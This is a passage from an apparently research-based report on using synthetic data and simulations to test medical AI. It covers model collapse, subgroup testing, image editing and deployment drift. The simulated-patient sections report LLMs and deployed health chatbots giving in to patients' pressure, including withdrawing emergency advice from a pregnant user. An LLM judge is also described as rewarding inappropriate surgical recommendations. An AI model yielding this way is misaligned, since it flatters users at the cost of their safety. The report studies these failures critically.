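The team tracked ten findings in the reports. By the fourth generation, mass, nodule and fracture had disappeared from the sample they analysed. The models mostly kept pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung) and an enlarged heart, which were the most common diagnoses. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 distinct words to about 200. In a separate experiment with generated X-ray images, pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became much less common, and the share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%.

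He and colleagues also trained a system to write reports from X-rays. It always received real images, but from the second round onwards it learned from synthetic reports. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The results for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, are harder to use because the article's figures conflict. According to one passage, detection fell from 82% to 30%, but according to another, the final model reported the condition in 95% of all images.

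A third experiment used 790 general clinical notes, with these results:

| Text | Distinct words | Distinct words ÷ all words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 18,970 | 0.042 | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 18,258 | 0.070 | 464 | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 10,988 | 0.040 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 7,494 | 0.026 | 303 | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 5,850 | 0.020 | 222 | 787 |

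Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower perplexity means better prediction. It rose 45-fold on real notes, but a developer who measured it only on synthetic text would have seen no problem. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, the last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output, close to the minimum of 1, and 211.5 on real reports.

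Measures of variety can mislead as well. One common measure, the ratio of distinct words to all words, rose in the first generation while the number of distinct medical terms fell. The contrast was sharper when He and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. The number of distinct words more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456, but the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Most of the new words were irrelevant to the patients' care.

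Generating more text did not solve the problem. When the team increased the number of synthetic X-ray reports to 25,000 by the fourth generation, the final vocabulary was 84 words, compared with 62 when the number stayed at 5,000. Adding real reports helped far more. When they made up a quarter of each training set, perplexity on real text ended at about 8 instead of 211.5.

### How much applies to a single test set

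A developer usually generates a test set once, with a generator fitted to real records, so the first synthetic generation is a better guide to such a test than the fourth. In the general notes, the first generation had 29% fewer distinct medical terms than the authentic text, but only 4% fewer distinct words.

Some of that 29% may be due to length. The ratios in the table imply about 447,000 words of authentic text but only 260,000 in the first generation, and shorter texts tend to contain fewer distinct terms. Length cannot explain the later decline from 464 terms to 222, because the synthetic sets were all of similar size. The study is therefore strong evidence that repeated training removes medical content, but weaker evidence of how much one round removes.

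Other evidence from the first generation suggests that even one pass makes the data worse. Two physicians edited generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. On average, they edited 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and about 88% in the last two generations. But these models were small by current standards, and the X-ray reports came from GPT-2 with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling at 0.95, which suppress unlikely words. A larger model with different settings might lose less.

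A developer can also train a generator partly on synthetic text without knowing it. He et al. report that 31.5% of US hospitals had already deployed generative AI in clinical work, so the notes that a developer regards as real data may include drafts by an LLM. For this reason, they recommend that hospitals permanently label AI-generated content in patient records.

### The Philips radiology reports

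Philips generated 4,000 radiology reports for its AutoImpression tool by prompting an existing LLM rather than training a generator on hospital records. The LLM could draw on whatever medical text was in its training data.

Philips compared the content of the two sets of reports by using software to extract diagnosis codes, counting only diagnoses that the text stated were present and that the software matched with high confidence. Philips had asked for randomised findings while keeping the original reason for the scan, so some synthetic reports may combine a reason and a finding that rarely occur together. The codes that appeared only in the synthetic set may therefore not be conditions that real patients have but the records lack.

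Philips also measured how similar each synthetic report was to its original. BioBERT, a language model specialised in biomedical text, converted both reports into lists of numbers, which were then compared. A score near 1 meant the lists were close. Most pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which MHRA describes as high but not identical clinical similarity. The score is useful only if it reflects what a clinician would notice, so two US board-certified radiologists rated 20 pairs from 1 to 5 for similarity of content, style and understandability. They also assessed each report on its own.

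The two radiologists' ratings barely agreed. The only significant correlation was negative (−0.52), for how professional the language of the real reports was. MHRA suggests that there may have been too few reports or too little training in how to apply the scale. One radiologist found the five-level scale difficult and suggested three levels.

Philips then compared the average of the two ratings with automatic metrics. The BioBERT score correlated with the ratings of clinical content at 0.39, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.06 to 0.71) included zero. ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, correlated with understandability at 0.44, with an interval that only just excluded zero. Sentence length also correlated significantly with the style ratings, but MHRA's report is inconsistent about whether this was the length in the real or the synthetic reports.

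With 20 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It could also have found a false one, because Philips tested seven metrics. If the metrics were independent and none was related to the ratings, the chance of at least one significant result would be 30%. MHRA nevertheless concludes that BioBERT and the diagnosis codes "effectively captured clinical differences". The codes did show a difference in content, but the evidence for BioBERT is too weak to support this conclusion. The two raters also disagreed, so their average is a poor standard for calibrating any metric.

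Philips used an LLM to score the 70 report summaries from 0 to 10 on three criteria besides accuracy. The radiologists who reviewed its scores agreed with 117 of 140 for clarity but only 91 of 140 for completeness, the lowest agreement among the four criteria. The completeness score should expose a summary that leaves out a dangerous finding.

The judge gave consistently high scores, often 9, and scored summaries higher when they included recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. The radiologists objected to some of the recommendations, such as advice to operate, which a radiologist would not normally give. A developer who tuned a product to this judge's scores could therefore make the product worse by encouraging unnecessary advice.

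The MHRA warns of circularity when one LLM evaluates another, because the evaluator may reinforce errors instead of independently checking for them. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, raise the same concern about generators that revise their text in response to a critic model, which may approve the generator's errors if it shares the same blind spots. Their survey covers synthetic consultations, handovers and patient messages, and most of the studies tested the trained models on more synthetic text. They also note that rewording text or adding noise to it varies only what the original already contained.

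### Realistic images can still be wrong

Philips checked whether its synthetic reports looked real and were statistically similar to real ones. Neither check shows that a test set covers the dangerous cases. Studies of medical images show that synthetic data can be strong in one of these three properties and weak in another.

It is now fairly easy to make generated patient data look real. RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026) reports a test in which 17 radiologists viewed a mix of real and AI-generated X-rays. Only 41% noticed the generated images without being told about them. After learning that some images were synthetic, the radiologists classified 75% correctly on average.

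A realistic image may still fail to show what the developer requested. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, for ultrasound images of the carotid artery in people with different body mass indexes (BMI). An expert rated the images 4 out of 5 for plausibility. The expert also tried to pick the image with the higher intended BMI in 50 pairs, and was right in 18, wrong in 16 and unable to decide in 16. If a developer used such images to test a product across body sizes, the labels would cover a range of sizes that the images did not show.

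Generated images were also less plausible when they showed disease. CT scans of normal kidneys scored 4.92 out of 5, but scans with kidney stones scored 3.40, and the expert described some stones as too round or artificial. In Doppler ultrasound, which shows blood flow, individual parts of the image were recognisable but contradicted one another. For example, the visible narrowing of an artery did not always match the measured speed of the blood.

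Generated data can also underrepresent patients who don't fit a stereotype. When the prompt specified only an older age, the generator could add large plaques or severe narrowing of the arteries. A test set made this way would contain too few older people with healthy arteries, so the developer might not discover that a product overdiagnoses disease in them.

Yet synthetic images can be useful even when a clinician can often tell them from real ones. A clinician distinguished Nano Banana's chest X-rays from real ones with 76% accuracy, but a model trained only on synthetic X-rays recognised pneumonia in one set of real images nearly as well as a model trained on the same number of real ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it, was 0.877, compared with 0.908 for the model trained on real images. The difference was not statistically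 significant, although Peng and colleagues had not designed the study to prove equivalence. This result concerns training, in which a model can learn the usual appearance of pneumonia from imperfect examples, whereas a test for rare failures depends on unusual appearances.

Reviewing images one at a time can miss a gap in the set. *Beyond visual realism* (2026) makes this point about synthetic scans of the coronary arteries. People differ in which artery supplies the back of the heart, but every scan in a set could look convincing and show the same arrangement.

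### Why statistical similarity overlooks rare cases

The usual automatic measure for synthetic images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses an image-recognition network to convert each image into a set of numbers, then compares the averages and spreads of those numbers between real and synthetic images. A lower FID means a closer match.

FID barely changes when a synthetic set omits a rare condition. Suppose a condition appears in 1 in 1,000 real images, and those images lie five standard deviations from the rest on one of the numbers FID uses. If the synthetic set omits them but is otherwise perfect, the average shifts by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 standard deviations. FID squares this shift, giving 0.000025, and the comparison of spreads adds less than 0.0002. For their first generation of X-rays, He and colleagues measured an FID of 22.9, so a developer would not notice the difference.

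Similarity scores can also miss details that matter to a model. In *Enhancing Privacy* (2025), synthetic CT and MRI scans looked realistic and scored well on standard similarity measures, but did not reproduce essential radiomic features in detail. Radiomic features are measurements of properties such as texture and shape that software calculates from a scan.

In a larger study, *Quality metrics of synthetic radiomics data do not predict improvement under simulated external validation* (*European Radiology*, June 2026), García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether quality scores predict how useful synthetic radiomic data will be. According to OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation*, they applied three generators to 50 public datasets, calculated five quality metrics and compared them with the change in a model's performance during external validation.

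Across all the results, quality scores correlated moderately with model performance, but the correlation disappeared within any one generator. This can happen when one generator tends to produce both higher scores and better models than another, even though the scores of individual datasets from the same generator don't predict how well the model will perform. Statisticians call drawing conclusions about individual cases from differences between groups an ecological fallacy. Choosing a generator by its quality scores led to worse performance than training on real data alone.

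Many developers rely on such metrics. Of the 160 studies in Folguera-Profitós's review, 101 reported an automatic assessment of image quality and only 50 included human readers. The review rated 60 of the 160 as having a low overall risk of bias. Automatic checks of individual images have limits too. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), between 53% and 92% of generated chest X-rays passed such checks, depending on the set and the evaluator. Another program could still easily identify some images with a perfect quality score as synthetic.

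### Scorecards and "synthetic trust"

Kahaki and colleagues' ScoreCard toolkit reports several properties separately instead of combining them into one score. Congruence measures how closely the synthetic and real distributions match. Coverage measures how much of the real variation the synthetic data span. To estimate coverage, the toolkit can plot each image as a point, outline the real and synthetic points separately, and divide the area the outlines share by the total area of both.

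The two measures can differ considerably. Kahaki and colleagues compared American mammograms with synthetic ones from a generator trained on Vietnamese patients. One measure of congruence was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, but the outlines shared only 41% of their combined area. For a generator trained on Swedish patients, the figures were 0.90 and 76%.

This improves on FID alone, but an outline around the points does not show whether the space inside it is filled. A rare condition that lies between common ones can be missing without changing the outline. The plot also reduces many features to the two directions in which the images vary most, and these may have little to do with disease.

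Another ScoreCard measure counts synthetic images with features outside the range of the real reference data. In the study, about 1–5% of the synthetic tissue images fell outside that range on individual features. These images may be faulty, but an accurate image of a condition missing from the reference data could also fall outside the range. Automatically deleting every out-of-range image would remove some of the cases that synthetic data can add to a test set.

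Kahaki and colleagues set no pass marks for their scores and are still studying how the scores relate to the performance of medical AI. They advise interpreting the scores alongside expert judgement and choosing features that matter for the product's intended use. Missing background information can prevent people from following this advice. The synthetic tissue dataset lacked 44% of the expected details about its images, compared with 12% for the real one. These gaps make it harder to check particular groups of patients.

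Koul and colleagues use the term "synthetic trust" for unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data, which comes from assuming that the data preserve the clinical validity and diversity of real populations. Passing a test on synthetic data can create the same confidence. To measure the problem, Koul and colleagues suggest criteria that include a difference of no more than 10% between the synthetic and real distributions. In the earlier example, conditions absent from the 50,000 records made up 1.2% of future cases, so a synthetic dataset could omit all of them and still meet that limit.

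They also propose that a model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, should drop by no more than 5% in under-represented groups. This check could reveal a failure that the overall comparison misses, but only if the developer knows which group to examine and has data from enough real patients in it.

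## Where synthetic tests outperform small real test sets

To check whether a product misses more disease in an under-represented group, a developer needs real patients from that group, and often has only a few dozen. Suppose a product detects a disease in 90% of all patients who have it, and in 34 of 40 (85%) from a minority group. The 95% confidence interval around the 85% runs from about 71% to 93%, so the product may miss anywhere from 7% to 29% of cases in the minority group, compared with 10% overall. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side would take about 1,200 minority patients with the disease.

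When too few real patients from a minority group are available for testing, a developer can train the product on real data as usual, then test it on a synthetic cohort of thousands of patients from that group. The real-synthetic gap is the difference between a model's measured performance on synthetic and on real test data. A synthetic cohort with a gap of 3 percentage points gives a better estimate than a test on 40 real patients, which has a typical sampling error of nearly 6 points, but a worse estimate than a test on 1,200 real patients, which has a sampling error of about 1 point.

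Van Breugel and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as 3S Testing, short for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing. They fitted a generator to a small real test set, then estimated the model's performance from the synthetic data and from the small real set. They compared both estimates with its performance on a much larger real dataset that the generator had never seen. For groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, the average error of the synthetic estimates was 41% smaller than that of the estimates from the small real set.

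They also predicted how seven models trained on American cancer patients would perform in Britain. They took some features from British patients and had the generator fill in the rest, using relationships in the American data. The predicted accuracy was wrong by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 25.8 points when they tested the models on American patients. The method assumes that those relationships hold in both countries.

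### Small groups in intensive care

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, applied the idea to two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III (38,129 patients) and eICU (113,380). Their models used a patient's first 24 hours of vital signs to predict death in intensive care or a stay of more than three days. They scored the models by AUROC. For predicting death, this is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

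Across all patients, their best generator had a real-synthetic gap of 0.003 to 0.014 AUROC, depending on the database and task. An older generator, HealthGen, had gaps of 0.13 to 0.19.

Synthetic data that work well for training a model can work less well for testing one. In predicting deaths in eICU, a model trained on data from another generator, TimeDiff, performed only 0.003 worse on real patients than a model trained on real data. But when the team tested a real-trained model on TimeDiff's synthetic patients, the gap was 0.019. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to generators averaging out rare patterns. A model can adapt to the smoother data during training, but not once it is finished.

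The team then divided the patients by age, sex and ethnicity into 32 groups. In each group, 80% of the real patients served as the reference for the model's true performance. The other 20% stood in for the small test set that a developer might have. In MIMIC-III, this small set had an average of about 107 patients and nine deaths per group. The team generated a synthetic cohort as large as the reference and compared the errors of the two estimates:

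| Database and task | Average error, small real set | Average error, synthetic cohort | Groups where the synthetic estimate was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The abstract reports a reduction in error of up to 50%, but these averages fall by 33% to 43%. All the study's percentages for this comparison are multiples of 4, which fits 25 groups but not 32. Some groups may be missing because AUROC cannot be calculated when, for example, nobody in a group died. If so, the results leave out the groups with the least data.

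### Ranking groups on chest CT

The same team ran a similar comparison with a classifier that detects COVID-19 on single chest CT slices. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to produce slices for a requested age group, sex and diagnosis. They used 71,037 real slices as the reference, generated a synthetic cohort of the same size, and used 16,761 real slices as the small test set.

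Each test set produced a ranking of the subgroups by how well the classifier performed in each. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, measured how closely each ranking matched the reference. For recall, the share of COVID-19 slices that the classifier detected, the correlation was 1.00 for the synthetic cohort and 0.68 for the small real set. For the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, the figures were 1.00 and 0.61. For the area under the precision-recall curve, the synthetic cohort's correlation was only 0.43.

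The team could rank only seven of the ten subgroups. The chance that two unrelated rankings of seven groups would match exactly is 1 in 5,040, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But seven groups in one dataset are limited evidence for trusting a generator's rankings elsewhere.

The synthetic cohort was less reliable for measuring how well the classifier performed in each group. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the synthetic estimate of the MCC was off by 0.081 on average and the real one by 0.183. In groups with more slices, the synthetic estimate was off by 0.178 and the real one by 0.070. The real set averaged 90 slices per patient, so in this study it gave more accurate estimates once a group had only about 17 patients.

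Ibrahim and colleagues write that synthetic minorities are useful "only as a rank-order identifier, not as an absolute estimator", although they also recommend the synthetic figures for groups with few real slices. Their overall results support using synthetic data only for ranking. The classifier's accuracy was 99.60% on the small real set and 98.69% on a synthetic set of the same size, which is one error in 250 slices compared with one in 76. A developer cannot use this test to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the 0.91-percentage-point gap between the two results is about 90 times that rate.

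A subgroup test also depends on whether the generator produces the requested subgroup. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of the synthetic slices but the requested age group in only 33–37%, where random guessing among the five groups would give 20%. Age may be hard to judge from a single slice, but a synthetic cohort labelled "women under 20" may still include many images more typical of older women.

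### What the generators had already seen

Ibrahim and colleagues divided the data in a way that favoured the synthetic cohorts in both studies. In the intensive-care study, they used 45% of each database to train the generator, 45% to train the prediction model and 10% to select the model's best version. They then took the reference patients from the generator's 45%. The generator had therefore trained on the patients whose results its output had to match, while the small real set contained none of them. A generator that memorised its training records would have done extremely well. The team names privacy audits, which can detect memorisation, as an immediate priority for further work.

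The team also used the generator's training patients as the reference when measuring the gap across all patients. This overlap does not explain the small gap by itself, because HealthGen trained on the same patients and did much worse. The team credits its best generator's result to extra training terms that pull the synthetic data towards the real distribution, which cut the gap by 70–90%. But a small gap measured this way shows only that the generator can reproduce the model's performance on patients in its training data, not on new patients. Anyone who holds those records can test the product on them directly. The synthetic cohort is more useful to an outsider, such as a regulator, who is not allowed to see the records. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this use, but it does not help a developer whose own records contain too few patients.

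In the CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on 62,829 slices, combined these with 24,969 others from a set rich in minority patients, and drew both the reference and the small test set from that pool. About 72% of the pool therefore overlapped with the generator's training data. The overlap was probably lower in the smallest groups, since the added slices came disproportionately from them, so the results for those groups may be less inflated than the average suggests.

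The 3S experiments are fairer evidence, because the generator learned only from the small test set and the reference was separate. They show that a generator can extract more information from the same few patients than a direct test does. But van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of patients.

None of these comparisons can show how a product handles a condition that nobody has collected, because the reference lacks it too. The measured gap can be close to zero even if the product fails in every patient with that condition. A small gap is evidence that the generator works for conditions in the reference, but it gives a developer no reason to assume the same for conditions missing from the reference.

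A large synthetic cohort can also make an estimate look more certain than it is, as in the example of 1,000 records generated from ten patients. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes work that found bias and badly miscalibrated intervals when analysts treated synthetic data as real. The spread across several generators is a better guide to the uncertainty. In the 3S experiments, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower than those calculated from the small real set and contained the true performance more often.

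### Inserting tumours into scans

A tester can add a tumour to an existing scan instead of generating a whole patient, and then knows exactly where the tumour is and how large. Added tumours can look convincing. In *LesionStudio* (2026), a physician found 26 of 30 lesions inserted into PET scans but could not tell them from real ones (an AUROC of 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5).

Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, used synthetic lung nodules to choose between vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They asked five models whether a CT slice showed a nodule, how large it was and which lobe of the lung it was in. They compared the models' ranking on 85,021 synthetic slices with their ranking on 26,085 real ones. The rank correlation was 0.98 for both presence and size, but 0.80 for lobe. The model best at naming the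 lobe on real slices never came first on synthetic ones.

The synthetic nodules were based on nodules in the same seven datasets that supplied the real slices, so Tushar and Rubin checked whether this overlap explained the agreement. They removed the synthetic nodules derived from one dataset at a time and tested whether the best model on the remaining synthetic slices was also the best on the real slices from that dataset. They presented each image in four ways, which gave 28 comparisons per task. The best model was the same in 26 comparisons for presence, 19 for size and none for lobe. The overlap therefore cannot explain all of the agreement on presence and size.

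Another of their experiments suggests why the results for lobe were different. They placed the same nodule in scans from different datasets and found that accuracy on presence and size depended more on the nodule, while accuracy on lobe depended more on the surrounding scan. Inserting nodules is a good way to test whether a model detects them, but a weaker way to test how well it interprets the surrounding anatomy.

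When a product fails on an inserted tumour, the generator may be at fault. *NodMAISI* (2025) compared its generator with an earlier one, MAISI-v2, by running a nodule detector on the output of each. The detector found all 43 nodules smaller than 10 mm in one set of real scans, 30 in the NodMAISI versions, and only 2 in the MAISI-v2 versions. A developer who had used only MAISI-v2 might have concluded that the detector missed almost all small nodules.

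### Changing one feature of a real image

Editing an image can reveal failures that are hard to see in an average score, because the tester can compare two images that differ in one respect. Peng and colleagues tested VisionFM, a model that recognises eye diseases, this way on retinal photographs covering 39 disease categories. Its AUROC on the original images was 0.994. When they added a moderate mosaic-like background pattern, the model's average confidence in the correct diagnosis fell from 0.996 to 0.822 for central serous chorioretinopathy (fluid under the retina) and from 0.983 to 0.857 for bleeding in front of the retina.

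Adding shadows to the images barely changed the AUROC, which fell to 0.992, but it lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.928 to 0.888. The latter is more sensitive to false alarms when each disease is uncommon. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed most of the effect.

Peng and colleagues also added a small calcified granuloma, a spot of scar tissue, to 100 normal chest X-rays. The model's average probability that these images were normal fell from 0.754 to 0.721, so some of its predictions shifted towards pneumonia. Removing text labels and side markers left its AUROC almost unchanged (0.965 before, 0.967 after), so the model evidently did not depend much on them. A test set of unedited X-rays could not have ruled out this shortcut.

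A drop in performance on edited images matters more if real images cause a similar drop. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners. They then used a generator to make the test images look as if they came from another manufacturer's scanners, and compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real images from those scanners. The correlation was 0.93 for the generated images and 0.30 for sharpening, the best of five simple edits.

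The correlation of 0.93 is high partly because the team combined results from both makes of scanner. Performance fell when the classifiers moved to one make and rose when they moved to the other, so a method could achieve a high correlation just by predicting whether performance would rise or fall. Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the results, was 0.49, meaning that the predicted changes put about three-quarters of all pairs of results in the right order. On mammograms, the correlation was 0.69 and the method underestimated how much performance fell.

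Stammel and colleagues kept the patients used for evaluation out of the generator's training data, which makes their comparison cleaner than the one in intensive care. But the generator was trained on other images from the target scanners. The team therefore recommends the method for "specific, represented distribution shifts", not for predicting performance in settings not represented in the generator's training data.

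When the physics of an imaging change is well understood, testers may not need images from the new setting. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) added noise to CT scans to imitate a lower radiation dose and averaged neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones. A nodule detector's sensitivity fell from 45.2% on the original scans to 42.1% at half the dose, and it fell further with thicker slices. A hospital that uses thick slices could learn this before installing the detector.

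### Simulated patients

To test a conversational product, a tester can keep the illness the same and change how the patient describes it. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients with six kinds of communication barrier, including poor memory, limited health literacy and anxiety. An LLM played the patient, and a separate step checked each answer against the patient's record, which kept the medical facts largely unchanged. Across 300 cases, combining two barriers reduced the diagnostic accuracy of seven LLMs by 15 to 25 percentage points. A test set that described the same cases in clear, orderly prose would not have shown that loss.

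Models that perform similarly on medical questions may also differ greatly under pressure. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, 2026) tested 19 LLMs in 1,425 conversations with simulated emergency patients who pushed for care that guidelines advise against. Individual models gave in between 0% and 100% of the time. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time, and six more than half the time.

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots already deployed on WhatsApp in Kenya, South Africa and India. Simulated users reported symptoms of an emergency, then played them down without adding any medical information. In Kenya, the chatbot initially kept its emergency advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. One user, who was 32 weeks pregnant, said her baby was moving less. The chatbot correctly treated this as urgent, but withdrew the advice after she remarked that babies sleep a lot.

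This chatbot would have passed a test that ended after its first answer. Testing longer conversations matters for mental health too. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which covers nine chatbots, the risk to simulated vulnerable users typically built up over several turns rather than coming from one disastrous reply.

After the Kenyan team revised its chatbot, it kept its emergency advice in every scenario of this kind. In South Africa, the revised chatbot refused seven times to reassure a parent whose child had possible meningitis, but it never advised anything more urgent than visiting a "clinic or pharmacy soon". The teams had revised the chatbots in response to these tests, so the later results are weaker evidence of how the chatbots would handle excuses that the tests did not include. The same LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the users and judged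 the conversations, and the two lead authors work for the company that makes the simulator. But readers can see the early failures in the transcripts without relying on the judge's scores.

### Conditions that testers can name and reproduce

These tests find failures when someone can name the conditions and a generator can reproduce them realistically. Mittal and colleagues had to specify that simulated users would resist advice, because they are unrealistically cooperative by default. *RadEdit* (2023), an earlier project that edited medical images for stress tests, acknowledges that people must first examine the data and the model to predict where failures may occur.

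Testers who check only the groups they have listed can miss the worst problem. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) added artificial marks to chest X-rays so that a classifier would perform worse on some groups of images. An analysis using only one known mark found a gap but missed a much larger one caused by a second mark. Algorithms that search for poorly performing groups found the hidden gap. Testers using such algorithms don't have to name every group, but the algorithms can only find groups that the test images contain.

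Synthetic tests can find failures that the tester did not predict. In Kenya, the software around the LLM could end a session when a user sent a polite acknowledgement such as "thanks". In one simulated conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, the user replied politely, and the session closed with the concern unresolved. Changing the LLM's instructions did not help, because the fault was in the software that routed the messages. The test found the fault because simulated users could send polite replies.

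Testers must also be able to reproduce a condition's effects, not just name it. *RadEdit* could not test organ-outlining models on enlarged hearts, because enlarging the heart in an image would also change the correct outline.

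## Failures that arise from use and not from the patient's data

Some failures depend on circumstances that no scan or patient record contains, such as how carefully a doctor reads the AI's output or whether another company has just updated its model. *Validation is not enough* (2026) points out that a product in routine care depends on workflows, record-keeping habits and local software that keep changing.

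In step 3 of their argument, the critics claim that a sandbox holds the conditions of use fixed. Most sandboxes do, but a better one might vary them. So for each kind of failure, it matters whether a sandbox could have reproduced it, whether the designers would have thought to try, and whether the failure was rare or merely untested.

### New equipment and new codes

Many products turn a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Developers who set the threshold in advance assume that their validation data will stay representative of new patients, as *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) notes. If new equipment shifts the scores, the same threshold produces different decisions.

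*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift of this kind in Google's mammography system. On 115,973 mammograms from 2015 and 2016, the system would have called back 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. In 2023 the team ran it at 12 sites in two London screening services without letting it affect care, using a threshold based on the older data. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

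The system could still separate cancers from normal breasts, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, so the fault was in the threshold. Newer scanners probably caused part of the problem. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The newer group included 4,692 women, so a breakdown by scanner could have revealed the problem before anyone installed the product.

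Smaller changes can matter too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an AI system flagged about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, but people could hardly see the difference. The audit itself covered 498 UK mammography machines and found seven models, some running up to seven versions of the control software at different sites. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines all used different processing settings. A developer could test a product on all these variations, but someone would first need to compile a list of them.

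Hospital records change in similar ways. Doctors record diagnoses using a standard list of codes, ICD-10, which gained new entries during the coronavirus pandemic. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024) reports that models trained on earlier codes performed worse from 2020 onwards because the frequencies of the codes and the relationships between them had changed. A test designed in 2018 could not have included the new codes, but it could have checked how a model responded to an unfamiliar one.

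If a hospital uses discharge codes to decide which patients had a disease, a new coding policy can also change a model's apparent accuracy even if its predictions stay the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) suggests that disease definitions based on laboratory values are less vulnerable to coding changes.

### Connections to local software

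A hospital has to connect a product to its own systems, but a sandbox usually supplies the inputs complete and in the right format. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Before testing the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues had to match each of the model's inputs to its equivalent in the local records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). A mistake in this matching could give the model wrong values, and no test on ready-made inputs would reveal it.

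Inputs can also arrive too late. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the second version of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that at four US health systems, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model gave no reliable warning. Epic knew about this weakness from its own tests, but how many patients it affects depends on how quickly each hospital draws and analyses blood.

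The output also has to reach the people who need it. When Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography system, the national screening software could not record AI results automatically. It also required a reason for calling a woman back, and the AI did not give one.

A sandbox can find integration faults if it includes the surrounding software, as the simulated conversations with the Kenyan health chatbot did.

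### Users who check less

The value of human review, which developers often count as a safeguard, depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a note-taking product makes a harmful error in 1 note in 100 and doctors catch 90% of these errors. Then 1 note in 1,000 goes into the record with a harmful error. If doctors come to trust the product and catch only half, the figure rises to 1 in 200, although the product has not changed. Even if the developer also halves the product's error rate, 1 note in 400 will contain an uncaught error, which is two and a half times the original 1 in 1,000.

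MHRA concluded from the second phase of its AI Airlock that human oversight may change over a product's life, and that treating it as a "fixed" safety control may be inadequate. Workshop participants discussed two ways this could happen. Staff using the NHS tool for summarising patient information might gradually read the summaries less closely as they got used to the tool being accurate. The developer of DeepX AI, which helps to triage skin lesions, was considering having clinicians confirm its output less often.

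The conclusion is based on the judgement of developers and experts, since the Airlock did not measure whether scrutiny declined. Participants suggested monitoring how long staff spend reviewing each output and how much they edit it. Both signals are ambiguous, because a doctor may make fewer edits when they are paying less attention or when the product has improved. It would be more direct to insert known errors into test cases and count how many the staff catch.

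Simulating a user who approves everything covers only the worst case. It is harder to predict how far real scrutiny will fall, because people who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift months later. The rarity of errors also weakens scrutiny, because reviewers who almost never see one have little reason to keep looking.

MHRA's experts cautioned against comparing a product with perfection. Some wanted automated transcription to make fewer than 1 error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee that accuracy in their own notes. The experts favoured judging errors by severity as well as frequency.

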